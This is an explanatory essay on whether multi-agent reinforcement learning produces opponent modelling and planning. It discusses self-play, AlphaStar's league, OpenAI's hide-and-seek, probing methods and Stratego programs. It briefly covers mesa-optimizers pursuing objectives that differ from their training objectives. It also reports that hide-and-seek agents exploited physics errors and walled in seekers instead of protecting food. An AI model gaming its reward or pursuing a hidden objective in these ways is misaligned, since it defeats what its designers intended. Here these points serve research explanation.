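# Opponent modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning as evidence of learned planning

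## What counts as modelling an opponent and what counts as planning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment as rivals, teammates or a mixture of the two, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent could therefore gain by predicting the others, which researchers call opponent modelling, and by working out in advance how they will respond. Engineers sometimes build in both abilities, but researchers disagree about whether they also arise from reward alone. Some think that other agents push a learner towards planning, some that strong play needs no model of the opponent, and some that hard tasks produce planning whether or not other agents are present. Part of the disagreement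 is about words, since "modelling" and "planning" can each mean something very simple or something demanding.

### Agents, policies and co-players

As an example, two agents play a small chase game on a grid, each moving one square per turn. The runner earns a point by reaching either of two exits, one on the left edge and one on the right. The chaser earns a point by landing on the runner's square before the runner reaches an exit. A wall in the middle hides the runner from the chaser for a few turns.

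The chaser's policy is the learned rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. In Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent carries an internal state z from step to step. After each action a, it receives a new observation o and updates the state using a state-update function SU, so that z′ = SU(z, a, o). The policy π then picks the next action, a′ = π(z′). In a recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its output back into itself, this internal state is called the hidden state and is a long list of numbers. The chaser needs this memory because, without it, it could not use earlier sightings of the runner once the runner was behind the wall.

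Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the sum. The sum depends on the rewards and when they arrive, not on how the agent chooses its actions, so two chasers that make the same catches at the same times score equally well even if one computes interception routes and the other uses a long list of reflexes.

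A model-free agent is trained only to get reward, with no built-in model of the environment and no built-in search. The usual contrast is DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and runs a hand-written tree search over it. The term "model-free" describes only the agent's design and doesn't specify what its weights compute after training.

Any other agent in the environment is a co-player, which is an opponent if its goals conflict with the agent's and a partner if it shares the agent's goal. The easiest source of co-players is the agent itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play can get stuck in a cycle. If the runner always goes left, the chaser learns to guard the left exit. The runner then learns to go right, the chaser follows,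 and the cycle repeats without either side improving. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, since every move loses to another. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes such cycles to learning that exploits one current policy, and its robots trained against a mixture of earlier opponents instead.

Population training widens the mix further by training several different agents together, so that each meets varied co-players. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of training for the video game StarCraft II, cites capture-the-flag agents in Quake III Arena as a success of the method. A league is a population in which some agents train to find weaknesses in others. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes a StarCraft league in which some agents maximised their chances against all opponents, while others aimed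 only to beat the main agent. A league for the chase game might include a runner that earns reward only by escaping the current chaser. If that chaser habitually leaves the left exit a turn too late, the runner will probably discover this weakness.

### Reaction, prediction, lookahead, search

Suppose a trained chaser arrives at the left exit just ahead of the runner. Quite different mechanisms could have taken it there.

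The chaser may only react to what the runner is doing now, for example by stepping each turn towards the runner's present square. Such a reaction can look like foresight. If every runner in training that opened with a step to the left went on to the left exit, a chaser following the rule "runner steps left, go to the left exit" would intercept those runners every time. The rule works because of a regularity in the training history, and the chaser computes nothing about the future. One could call that rule a tacit prediction, but it is more useful to ask whether the chaser holds information about the runner's future beyond what its current view already reveals.

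An agent has an opponent model if it contains information about a co-player's goals, abilities or next actions. The model is built in if engineers designed a module for it, and learned if it arose from reward alone. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function that takes in part of the interaction history and predicts some property of the other agent, such as its next action, its goals, or a class like "aggressive". Even simple methods meet this definition. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player models the other by counting how often it has made each move.

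Agents can also use predictions in very different ways. Albrecht and Stone describe one agent that feeds predicted actions into a planning procedure, and another that predicts only the opponent's class and then picks a precomputed strategy known to work against that class. A chaser of the second kind encodes in its hidden state that this runner goes left, which triggers a stored routine. The chaser predicts the runner's behaviour without working out the consequences of its own moves.

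Lookahead means computing what would follow from a possible action before choosing it. For example, a chaser might compute that if it steps left now and the runner keeps going, it will stand beside the exit one turn early. This computation requires some assumption about the runner, but not necessarily a model of that particular runner. Classic chess programs used minimax, which assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply.

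Lookahead can be much simpler than search. For example, a chaser could predict the outcome of a single habitual move and switch to a fixed alternative if the runner would slip past. This isn't search because the chaser doesn't compare candidate moves or score anything.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The learning algorithm that adjusts a network's weights meets this definition, and they call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also meets it, they call the network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", the counterpart of "meta"). Because the definition concerns internal structure, behaviour alone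 cannot show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it does not optimize anything, since a human designer did the searching. Similarly, a few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training a network to play it need not produce one that searches.

The definition matters for AI safety because the network's objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Training rewards the chaser for catches, but a chaser that searches might score positions by closeness to the runner. Getting closer goes along with catching in most training games, but no longer does once a runner learns to lure the chaser away from the exits. A chaser that relies on reflexes can also fail, but it will not search for new ways to pursue the wrong objective.

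Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with evolution, a base optimizer that selected for reproductive fitness and produced human brains, which plan in pursuit of other things. They do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. The wider question comes from biology, where researchers have long argued over why some animals evolved large brains and flexible planning. The social brain hypothesis, associated with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, attributes these traits to group life, in which an animal has to keep track of allies and rivals who are keeping track of it. Ecological hypotheses attribute them to the demands of getting food, such as remembering where scattered fruit grows and when it ripens. Applied to training, these hypotheses become guesses about whether co-players or hard tasks produce planners.

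### A test of planning

Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning required an agent to use an explicit model of its environment, which excluded model-free agents by definition. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) were looking for planning in a model-free agent, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses a definition that could include one. It defines a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. An agent counts as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, by whatever method, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, not the use of a model during training to improve a policy. By this definition, they found that their agent plans when playing Sokoban, a one-player puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

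The evaluation requirement matters most for telling a plan from a habit. Suppose an investigator can read the chaser's next six moves off its hidden state. Those moves could be a plan, or a habit that was going to unfold anyway. Bush and colleagues looked for signs that their agent avoided or improved bad plans. In the chase game, the equivalent would be a network that represents a route towards the left exit, then changes it before the chaser has moved because the runner would get there first. The influence requirement excludes the more unusual case of a network that computes and compares routes in one part while another part moves by reflex.

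In a one-player puzzle, the consequences of a move depend only on the walls and boxes. In the chase game they also depend on the runner's reply, so the chaser cannot plan a route without some assumption about how the runner will move. It could use a learned opponent model, assume the worst case, or use its own policy to predict the runner's moves. But an agent can also model its opponent without planning, so having an opponent model does not by itself show that it plans.

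An agent can pass this test without being a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers, but their definition requires an objective explicitly represented inside the system, which the three requirements do not. An agent could discard bad routes using learned rules of thumb about dead ends, without ever scoring a route.

### Evidence from behaviour, from probes and from interventions

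Few studies have tested any of this on multi-agent systems. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) called interpretability in their field "anecdotal". Three kinds of evidence are available in principle, and they differ considerably in what they can prove.

Behaviour with unfamiliar co-players is the easiest evidence to collect. Agents that train together may fit one another's habits so closely that they fail with strangers, which is known as co-adaptation. For example, a chaser that has met only runners that go left first may perform well until a runner doubles back. Success with strangers therefore rules out the narrowest kind of habit, but it does not reveal the mechanism, because a wide enough set of reflexes would also succeed. Failure is just as ambiguous, because a chaser that plans carefully using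 a wrong model of the runner will still go to the wrong exit.

To examine what the trained chaser represents internally, researchers can freeze its weights, let it play a few thousand games, record its hidden state at every turn, and label each recording with the exit that the runner eventually reached. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the recording, and test it on new games. The probe is usually linear, meaning it only takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. If it predicts the right exit 90% of the time while the runner is still mid-grid, the hidden state contains information about where the runner is going.

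Even if a probe can predict the runner's exit from the agent's activations, training may not have put that information there. One control is to train the same probe on the raw observation. If the runner's position on the grid already reveals its exit, this probe will do about as well as the one trained on activations, and the network has added nothing. Bush and colleagues used this baseline to check that their probes were reading predictions from the agent rather than computing them. A recurrent agent's hidden state draws on many past observations, so a probe trained on it may outperform one trained on a single frame only because the agent remembers earlier frames.

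The other control trains the probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Studies reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) found that a probe can decode significant information even from random features. A random recurrent network still mixes recent observations into its hidden state, and a classifier can often recover them. Only the margin over the random network is evidence of learning. A further check tests the probe itself by training it on randomly shuffled labels. Belinkov reports that non-linear probes tend to do well on these labels, probably by memorising them, while linear probes mostly do not.

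Even if the chaser's probe passes all of these tests, so that the fact is decodable and training put it there, the chaser may still not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with language networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. Probes on the resulting networks still told past from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as probes on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' pretrained word vectors; in a separate comparison, accuracy on tense dropped to between 60% and 63% when the word vectors started out random. A game agent usually has no pretrained vectors to start from. But Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks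 encoded a property well above chance when it was noise with respect to the task, and nothing about that result is specific to language.

Probe results are harder to interpret in games because players respond to each other. The runner responds to the chaser, so the chaser's intended move helps predict the runner's next one. A probe that appears to decode the chaser's prediction of the runner's move may instead be decoding the chaser's own intention. The two are even harder to separate in self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the agent.

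Showing that an agent uses encoded information requires a causal intervention, in which the experimenter changes an internal activation and sees whether behaviour changes as predicted. One method is to erase the information. If the probe has found a direction w in activation space that encodes the runner's exit, the experimenter replaces the activation h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which removes the component along w, and lets the game continue. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that erasure may leave traces of the information or damage neighbouring information. Bush and colleagues instead added their probes' direction vectors to the agent's memory to steer it onto a different route, and compared the effect with that of vectors from random probes scaled to a similar length. Without this comparison, the change in behaviour might be only the result of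 disturbing the network.

Activation patching swaps. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure for language models, and it carries over to the chase game:

1. Choose two games that differ in one fact, for example that the runner is making for the left exit in one and for the right exit in the other.
2. Run the chaser through the "left" game and save its activations.
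3. Run it through the "right" game, but overwrite selected activations with the saved ones.
4. See whether the chaser now heads left.

If it does, those activations were enough to carry the difference. Patching in the opposite direction, to see what breaks a behaviour instead of what restores it, tests whether they were necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components is enough to send the chaser left, corrupting one of them changes nothing. Networks also contain backup components that become active when others fail. In one study that they cite, backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A null result is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a fact.

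The choice of games also matters, because patching traces whatever differs between the two runs. If the runner stands in different squares, the patch may carry over its present position, which would make even a purely reactive chaser turn left. To isolate a prediction, the two games must give the chaser the same current view and differ only in their history. For example, the chaser could see the same empty grid in both games, with the runner hidden behind the wall after approaching it from different sides.

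Even a clean result of that kind shows only that the chaser uses a prediction, because a chaser with a stored routine for runners that go left would produce the same result. Evidence of lookahead has to involve the consequences of moves that the chaser has not made and may never make. An experimenter would have to change the network's representation of one option's outcome, without changing its information about the runner, and find that the chaser then avoids that option.

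## The case that other agents push a learner towards planning

The best-known statement of this view, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), begins with a thought experiment about Go. A single player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. A second player then joins and places a white stone after each black one. The white stones block the black territory, and the result is Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

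### The autocurriculum argument

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, write that "understanding intelligence demands a multi-agent context". They begin by noting that in small worlds that never change, reinforcement learning agents settle into repeating the same actions in the same situations, so they get no new data and stop improving. Researchers can postpone this by building more environments, but building them is slow, and Leibo and colleagues call the shortage of environments "the problem problem".

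Co-players offer a way around it, because each one's improvement changes the task for the others. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum, where a challenge is a change in how much a policy is worth compared with other policies. In the chase game, guarding the left exit loses its value once the runner has learned to go right. The chaser needs no curiosity to try something else, because ordinary reward-seeking moves it away from a policy that has stopped earning reward. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". Self-play also keeps the difficulty about right. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that a beginner training against a grandmaster would never win a game, and so would get no signal to learn from.

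Recent work repeats the argument. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) contrasts single-agent training, where learning stops once the agent has mastered its task, with groups of learners that keep pushing one another to adapt. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, express the difference mathematically. In a standard single-agent problem, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s is the same whatever the agent's policy. Among agents that adapt, it depends on the policy π and is written P_π(s′ | s, a). For example, a chaser that steps left will get a different result if it has stepped left in each of the last thousand games, because the runner has learned from those games. The more a policy exploits a regularity, the more reason other agents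 have to remove it. Trivedi and colleagues write mainly about AI systems released into markets and institutions, but the point also applies to training.

So far the argument is only that learning will continue, not that it will lead to planning. Leibo and colleagues mention planning only in passing, as one of several individual abilities that researchers should not study in isolation. The link to planning comes from the social brain hypothesis. In the version that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe, better social cognition helps an animal predict and control others and makes the animal itself harder to predict. Its rivals then gain from getting better at prediction too, which leads to a cognitive arms race.

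Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, "not habitat difficulty". That is more confident than the long dispute with ecological hypotheses allows. They also cite language models that begin to reason through an internal debate when training rewards them only for accurate reasoning. This example fits the view rather badly because the models picked up the habit from solving problems without a co-player, although their earlier training text was full of human conversation.

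The argument also conflates adaptation over many games with prediction within a single game. When the runner changes its habits over thousands of games, the training algorithm can adjust the chaser's weights to match, and the chaser need not predict anything during a game. Prediction within a game helps when the chaser meets many different runners, cannot tell beforehand which one it faces, and can pick up clues during play. The argument is therefore most convincing for agents that train with varied opponents.

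An adaptive co-player does not punish every fixed habit either. Suppose the chaser catches the runner whenever it guards the exit that the runner chooses. A chaser that always guards the left exit will end up catching nobody, but one that tosses a fair coin each game will catch the runner half the time, whatever the runner does. When both players choose this way, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Leibo and colleagues expect autocurricula to approach such an equilibrium in games with few strategies, and they see more room for continued novelty in games as large as chess and Go. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are less hopeful about two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. As skill rises in these games, the possible policies shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle. Leibo and colleagues themselves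 answer "Perhaps not" when they ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), which plays StarCraft II, was an elaborate attempt to supply that variety. Two players gather resources, build armies and scout each other on a map that hides much of what the opponent is doing. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the agent as model-free. Its policy is a recurrent network.

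A network first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. It then became the starting point for twelve learning agents, four for each of the game's three races (factions with different units). Each group of four had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. During training, the system regularly saved frozen copies of these agents as new opponents, creating almost 900 in 44 days.

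The main agents have to beat all the agents in the league. They play 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% are against earlier main agents that they can no longer beat and against past main exploiters.

A main exploiter only has to beat the main agents. Once it defeats all three in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the system saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the human-imitating network to look for a weakness again. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. They train against all past players, and each time the system saves a copy of one, it has a 25% chance of being reset. Google DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat every possible opponent.

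To choose among past players, the system uses a matchmaking rule. If the learning agent beats opponent B in a fraction x_B of their games, the probability that it plays B next is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which grows as the agent's win rate falls. The exponent p sets how sharply the rule concentrates on hard opponents. A second weighting, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near the agent's own level, and the system uses it for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling. If an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the rules divide its games as follows.

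| Weighting | Opponent beaten 90% | Opponent beaten 50% | Opponent beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − x (p = 1) | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − x)² (p = 2) | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

With p = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64/0.90, or 71%, of the games. If the agent then learns to beat this opponent 80% of the time, the opponent's weight drops to 0.04 and its share of the games falls to 13%. Training shifts to the opponent that the agent now does worst against, the one it beats half the time, which gets 83% of the games.

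The rule matters most when a strong counter-strategy is rare. In a league of 100 players, an agent might beat 99 of them 90% of the time and the last one only 10% of the time. Uniform matchmaking would spend 1% of games on the last player, so the agent could ignore that player with almost no effect on its average win rate. With p = 2, that player takes 0.81/(0.99 + 0.81), or 45%, of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's worst result instead of its average.

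Training in the league made the main agents stronger. In smaller experiments on one map, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. Main agents also improved over training against held-out opponents that followed specific human strategies. In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone, so the main agents mostly improved instead of cycling between strategies. The final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but they played under anonymous accounts, so these games did not test whether people could learn to exploit them through repeated play.

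Competition alone did not produce this strength. In a separate comparison, training reached a rating of 1540 with human data and 149 without any.

The league selects for robustness to many strategies, which an agent can achieve without knowing which opponent it faces. Suppose half of all opponents attack early on the ground and the other half attack later from the air. A specialised defence wins 90% of games against the attack it suits and 20% against the other, while a cautious defence wins 65% against both. An agent that identifies the attack with probability q and picks the matching defence wins 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) of its games. This beats the cautious defence only if q is above about 64%. An opponent that trains under the same pressure will also learn to disguise its attack, which lowers q. The arms race that makes prediction valuable can therefore also make it so unreliable that the cautious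 defence wins more games.

AlphaStar's results do not show which of these routes it took. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, added opponent modelling as a "new ability" rather than relying on the league to produce it, so that agents would respond more to what the opponent was doing. This suggests that other researchers saw room for better opponent modelling, but it does not prove that AlphaStar lacked a learned opponent model.

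### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek study is a vivid example of an autocurriculum because the strategies are visible on screen. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a simulated arena with randomly placed walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can push objects and lock them in place. Each game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96. At every step after that, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The only other reward signal is a penalty for leaving the play area, so the agents are not directly rewarded for touching a box.

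At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push ramps up to the shelters and climb in. After another 10 million games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were using the locked ramps to climb onto boxes and "surf" them across the arena to the shelters. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

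Adaptive opponents alone did not produce all of this, and a varied physical world seems to have mattered about as much. Six stages appeared when walls, object positions and team sizes were random, and four appeared without walls. Only two appeared with one agent per side, a fixed set of boxes, fixed starting positions and no walls.

The agents' training also drew on information hidden from the agents. Alongside each policy, Baker and colleagues trained a second network to predict future reward, and gave it information about everything in the arena, including what the agent couldn't see. Without the hidden information, training with the same amount of compute never got past ramp use. AlphaStar's reward-predicting network similarly received the opponent's observations. In a test against fixed opponents, removing them cut the average win rate from 82% to 22%. In both projects, the policy never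 received the hidden information, but its training signal depended on that information.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything general by giving them five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared agents pretrained on hide-and-seek with agents trained from scratch and with agents pretrained by a curiosity-style method, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely encountered.

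| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes slide left or right behind a wall, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, and lock them | Slightly better than both |
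| Construction From Blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, reached slightly more slowly |

Baker and colleagues say the differences are not drastic. They suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be reused, and that the gains came from reusing learned features of the scene.

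Tests on agents from different stages of training are more revealing. On Lock and Return, performance rose at every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first, as one would expect if the arms race kept improving memory. Performance fell on Object Counting, a probe of the kind described earlier, with a frozen random network as a baseline. Agents from the first stage, which could only run and chase, did much better than every baseline, but later agents lost the ability. On the two construction tasks, agents from before any tool use did about as well as those from later stages, so learning to use tools had little measurable effect on later building.

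None of the five tasks includes another agent, so they cannot show whether hiders predict seekers. They are also a weak test of planning, because an agent can improve at finding its way back just by remembering more.

Language models give somewhat more encouraging results on transfer. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained them by self-play on zero-sum games and reports gains of up to 10% across eight reasoning benchmarks. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on that work, describes domain specificity as a fundamental barrier to transferring what models learn in games. Better benchmark scores would not show whether a model had learned to reason about its opponent or just to reason more carefully.

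### Tricks or foresight

A sceptic could see the same hide-and-seek games as a long list of tricks. Box surfing works only because the simulator lets agents push themselves along while standing on a box they are holding. Some hiders ran off with boxes as shields, and some agents exploited errors in the physics. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues hoped they would build large forts around it. The hiders instead pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in.

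Even the ramp defence, which looks most like foresight, can be explained more simply as a habit. The hiders lock the ramps before any seeker has moved, but they would do the same if they had only learned to lock ramps at the start of every game. This habit would spread through training because games that began this way went better. The hiders also took ten million games to find the defence, which is a long time given that it is fairly obvious once one considers what a seeker could do with a ramp.

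*AgentGarten* (2026) adds to this suspicion. It revisited hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, using pretrained agents that reason about past games and revise how they act. These agents quickly reached strategies that mirror the milestones of the 2019 study. Learning what boxes and ramps can do, which is knowledge about objects rather than opponents, probably took up much of the original training time.

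However, tricks such as box surfing are not evidence against planning either. A planner with an accurate model of the simulator would also find box surfing, and would use it if it worked. The objection shows only that clever behaviour cannot settle whether the agents plan. Defenders of the view have to say what should be found inside the agents, and some definite predictions do follow from the view.

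Agents trained against varied co-players should acquire opponent models that pass the probing controls and causal interventions described earlier. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report behaviour consistent with this prediction in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents trained against a diverse set of co-players and learned to work out a good response to each one during play, without built-in assumptions about how co-players learn.

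If this view is right, the learner should also consider its opponent's choices when it looks ahead, since the runner's route depends on what the chaser does next. Trivedi and colleagues stress this dependence and argue that it makes prediction alone inadequate in real societies, because people respond to being predicted. In a small game, the chaser can still work out that if it steps left, the runner will turn right, so it should hold the middle.

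Finally, agents trained with others should show more opponent modelling and more lookahead than agents trained alone. For opponent modelling this is almost trivially true, since a solitary agent has nobody to model. The prediction about lookahead could turn out false, and a fair test would need tasks of similar difficulty with and without co-players. A cleaner experiment would train one group of agents against opponents that keep adapting and another against an equally varied set of opponents with fixed policies. If adaptation itself drives planning, the first group should look further ahead. Equal lookahead in the two groups would mean that the variety of opponents was responsible, and a sufficiently varied puzzle might then produce as much planning.

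## The case that strong play needs no model of the opponent

In two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and the chase game, a player can in principle protect itself against every possible opponent without learning anything about the one it is facing. The arms-race argument depends on the assumption that an agent which cannot predict its rivals will fall behind them, and that assumption is false in this large class of games.

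### The equilibrium guarantee

Let u(π, σ) be the average payoff to a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses policy σ. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v, and that the player has some policy π* for which

u(π*, σ) ≥ v for every σ.

This π* is the player's half of a Nash equilibrium, like the coin toss that protected the chaser from an adapting runner. The inequality holds against opponents the player has never met, and even against one who has studied π* in full.

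In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time and earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does. Suppose the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A player who always answers with paper earns

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25

per round, so knowing this opponent's habits is worth a quarter of a point each time. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the paper player loses a full point every round. A player can compromise by choosing paper outright in 20% of rounds and using the equilibrium mix in the rest. That earns 0.05 per round from the rock-lover and risks at most 0.2 per round against someone cleverer. Opponent modelling brings in extra winnings from weak opponents, but it adds nothing to the player's safety.

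A short match may also provide too little evidence to model the opponent. An opponent who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability has about a 9% chance of playing rock at least ten times in twenty rounds, so a player who sees ten rocks and switches to paper may be reacting to noise.

Rock-paper-scissors makes equilibrium play look weaker than it is, because no opponent can make a mistake against it. In more complex games, many errors hurt the opponent even if nobody predicted them. A chess player who leaves a queen undefended will lose it to any competent opponent.

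Reinforcement learning might find the theorem's π* through self-play alone. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. If real training came close to this, an agent could become very strong by playing only against itself, and its weights would not need to store anything about any particular opponent.

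The guarantee does not extend to games with partners. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor can pass if both step to their left or both step to their right, and either arrangement is an equilibrium. But someone who has learned to step left will collide with someone who has learned to step right, even though each is following an equilibrium strategy.

### Hidden information and beliefs

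Defenders of opponent modelling have a good reply in games with hidden information. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's Flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are, but they learn what a piece is only when it fights. A player must therefore act on beliefs about hidden pieces, and those beliefs depend on how the opponent behaves.

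Suppose an unknown piece starts chasing the player's 8, a high-ranking piece. To keep the example small, the chasing piece must be either the opponent's single 10, which would capture the 8, or one of eight weak Scouts. If this opponent would chase with the 10 80% of the time and with any given Scout 5% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

P(10 | chase) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 8 × 0.05) = 67%.

If the opponent bluffs more, chasing with a Scout 20% of the time, the probability falls to 33%. The player should then treat the same move as much less of a threat than if the opponent bluffed less.

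Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain why hidden information makes games harder than chess or Go. In chess, the value of a move is the value of the position it leads to. When information is hidden, a move's value also depends on what the players would have done earlier with other pieces or cards, because that determines what an observer should infer from the moves they made.

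The reply is correct, but it shows only that hidden information requires assumptions about how a competent opponent plays. Self-play can supply these without the agent learning who its opponent is. An equilibrium player needs bluffing rates for its opponent, but it uses those of an equilibrium opponent, whoever it is playing. If the real opponent bluffs more often than that, the player's beliefs about the pieces will be wrong, but the inequality above still holds. The agent also doesn't have to compute beliefs as a separate step. A network could learn directly that fleeing from such a chase 40% of the time works well, without ever representing the probability of a 10.

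### Stratego with and without search

DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash is the clearest attempt to build a strong player on the equilibrium argument alone. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained it by self-play, without search, human games or an explicit model of the opponent (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The network's input consists of the player's own pieces, the types that each enemy piece could still be, and the last 40 moves.

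Ordinary self-play tends to circle an equilibrium instead of settling on it, as the runner and chaser did with their two exits. DeepNash avoids this with an algorithm called Regularised Nash Dynamics, which repeats three steps:

1. Fix a reference policy π_reg and change the rewards. A player who takes action a with probability π(a) pays a penalty of η log(π(a)/π_reg(a)), and the opponent receives that amount. The constant η sets the strength of the pull towards the reference.
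2. Train in this modified game. Actions that do better than average become more likely, and the penalty makes the policies settle at a single fixed point.
3. Use that fixed point as the new reference and start again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium is 50% heads for both. With a reference strategy of 99.9% heads, the first round settles at about 90% heads for one player and 26% for the other, and further rounds bring both closer to 50%. Convergence is provable in small games of this kind. In Stratego the evidence is only empirical, because measuring DeepNash's distance from equilibrium requires finding the best counter-strategy to it, which is computationally infeasible.

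DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon platform in April 2022, which put it third among the site's ranked players. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs, none of which it had met in training. In one game it chased an 8 with a Scout as if the Scout were the 10. The human opponent tried to trap the Scout with the Spy, the one weak piece that can capture a 10, and lost the Spy. For convenience, Perolat and colleagues call this bluffing, as a human observer would. It need not involve any thought about what the opponent believes, since an equilibrium policy must sometimes move weak pieces as if they were strong to avoid revealing which pieces are strong.

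Sokota and colleagues' system, Ataraxos, played 20 games in 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, whom they call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The series took three weeks, and the researchers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at that year's world championship.

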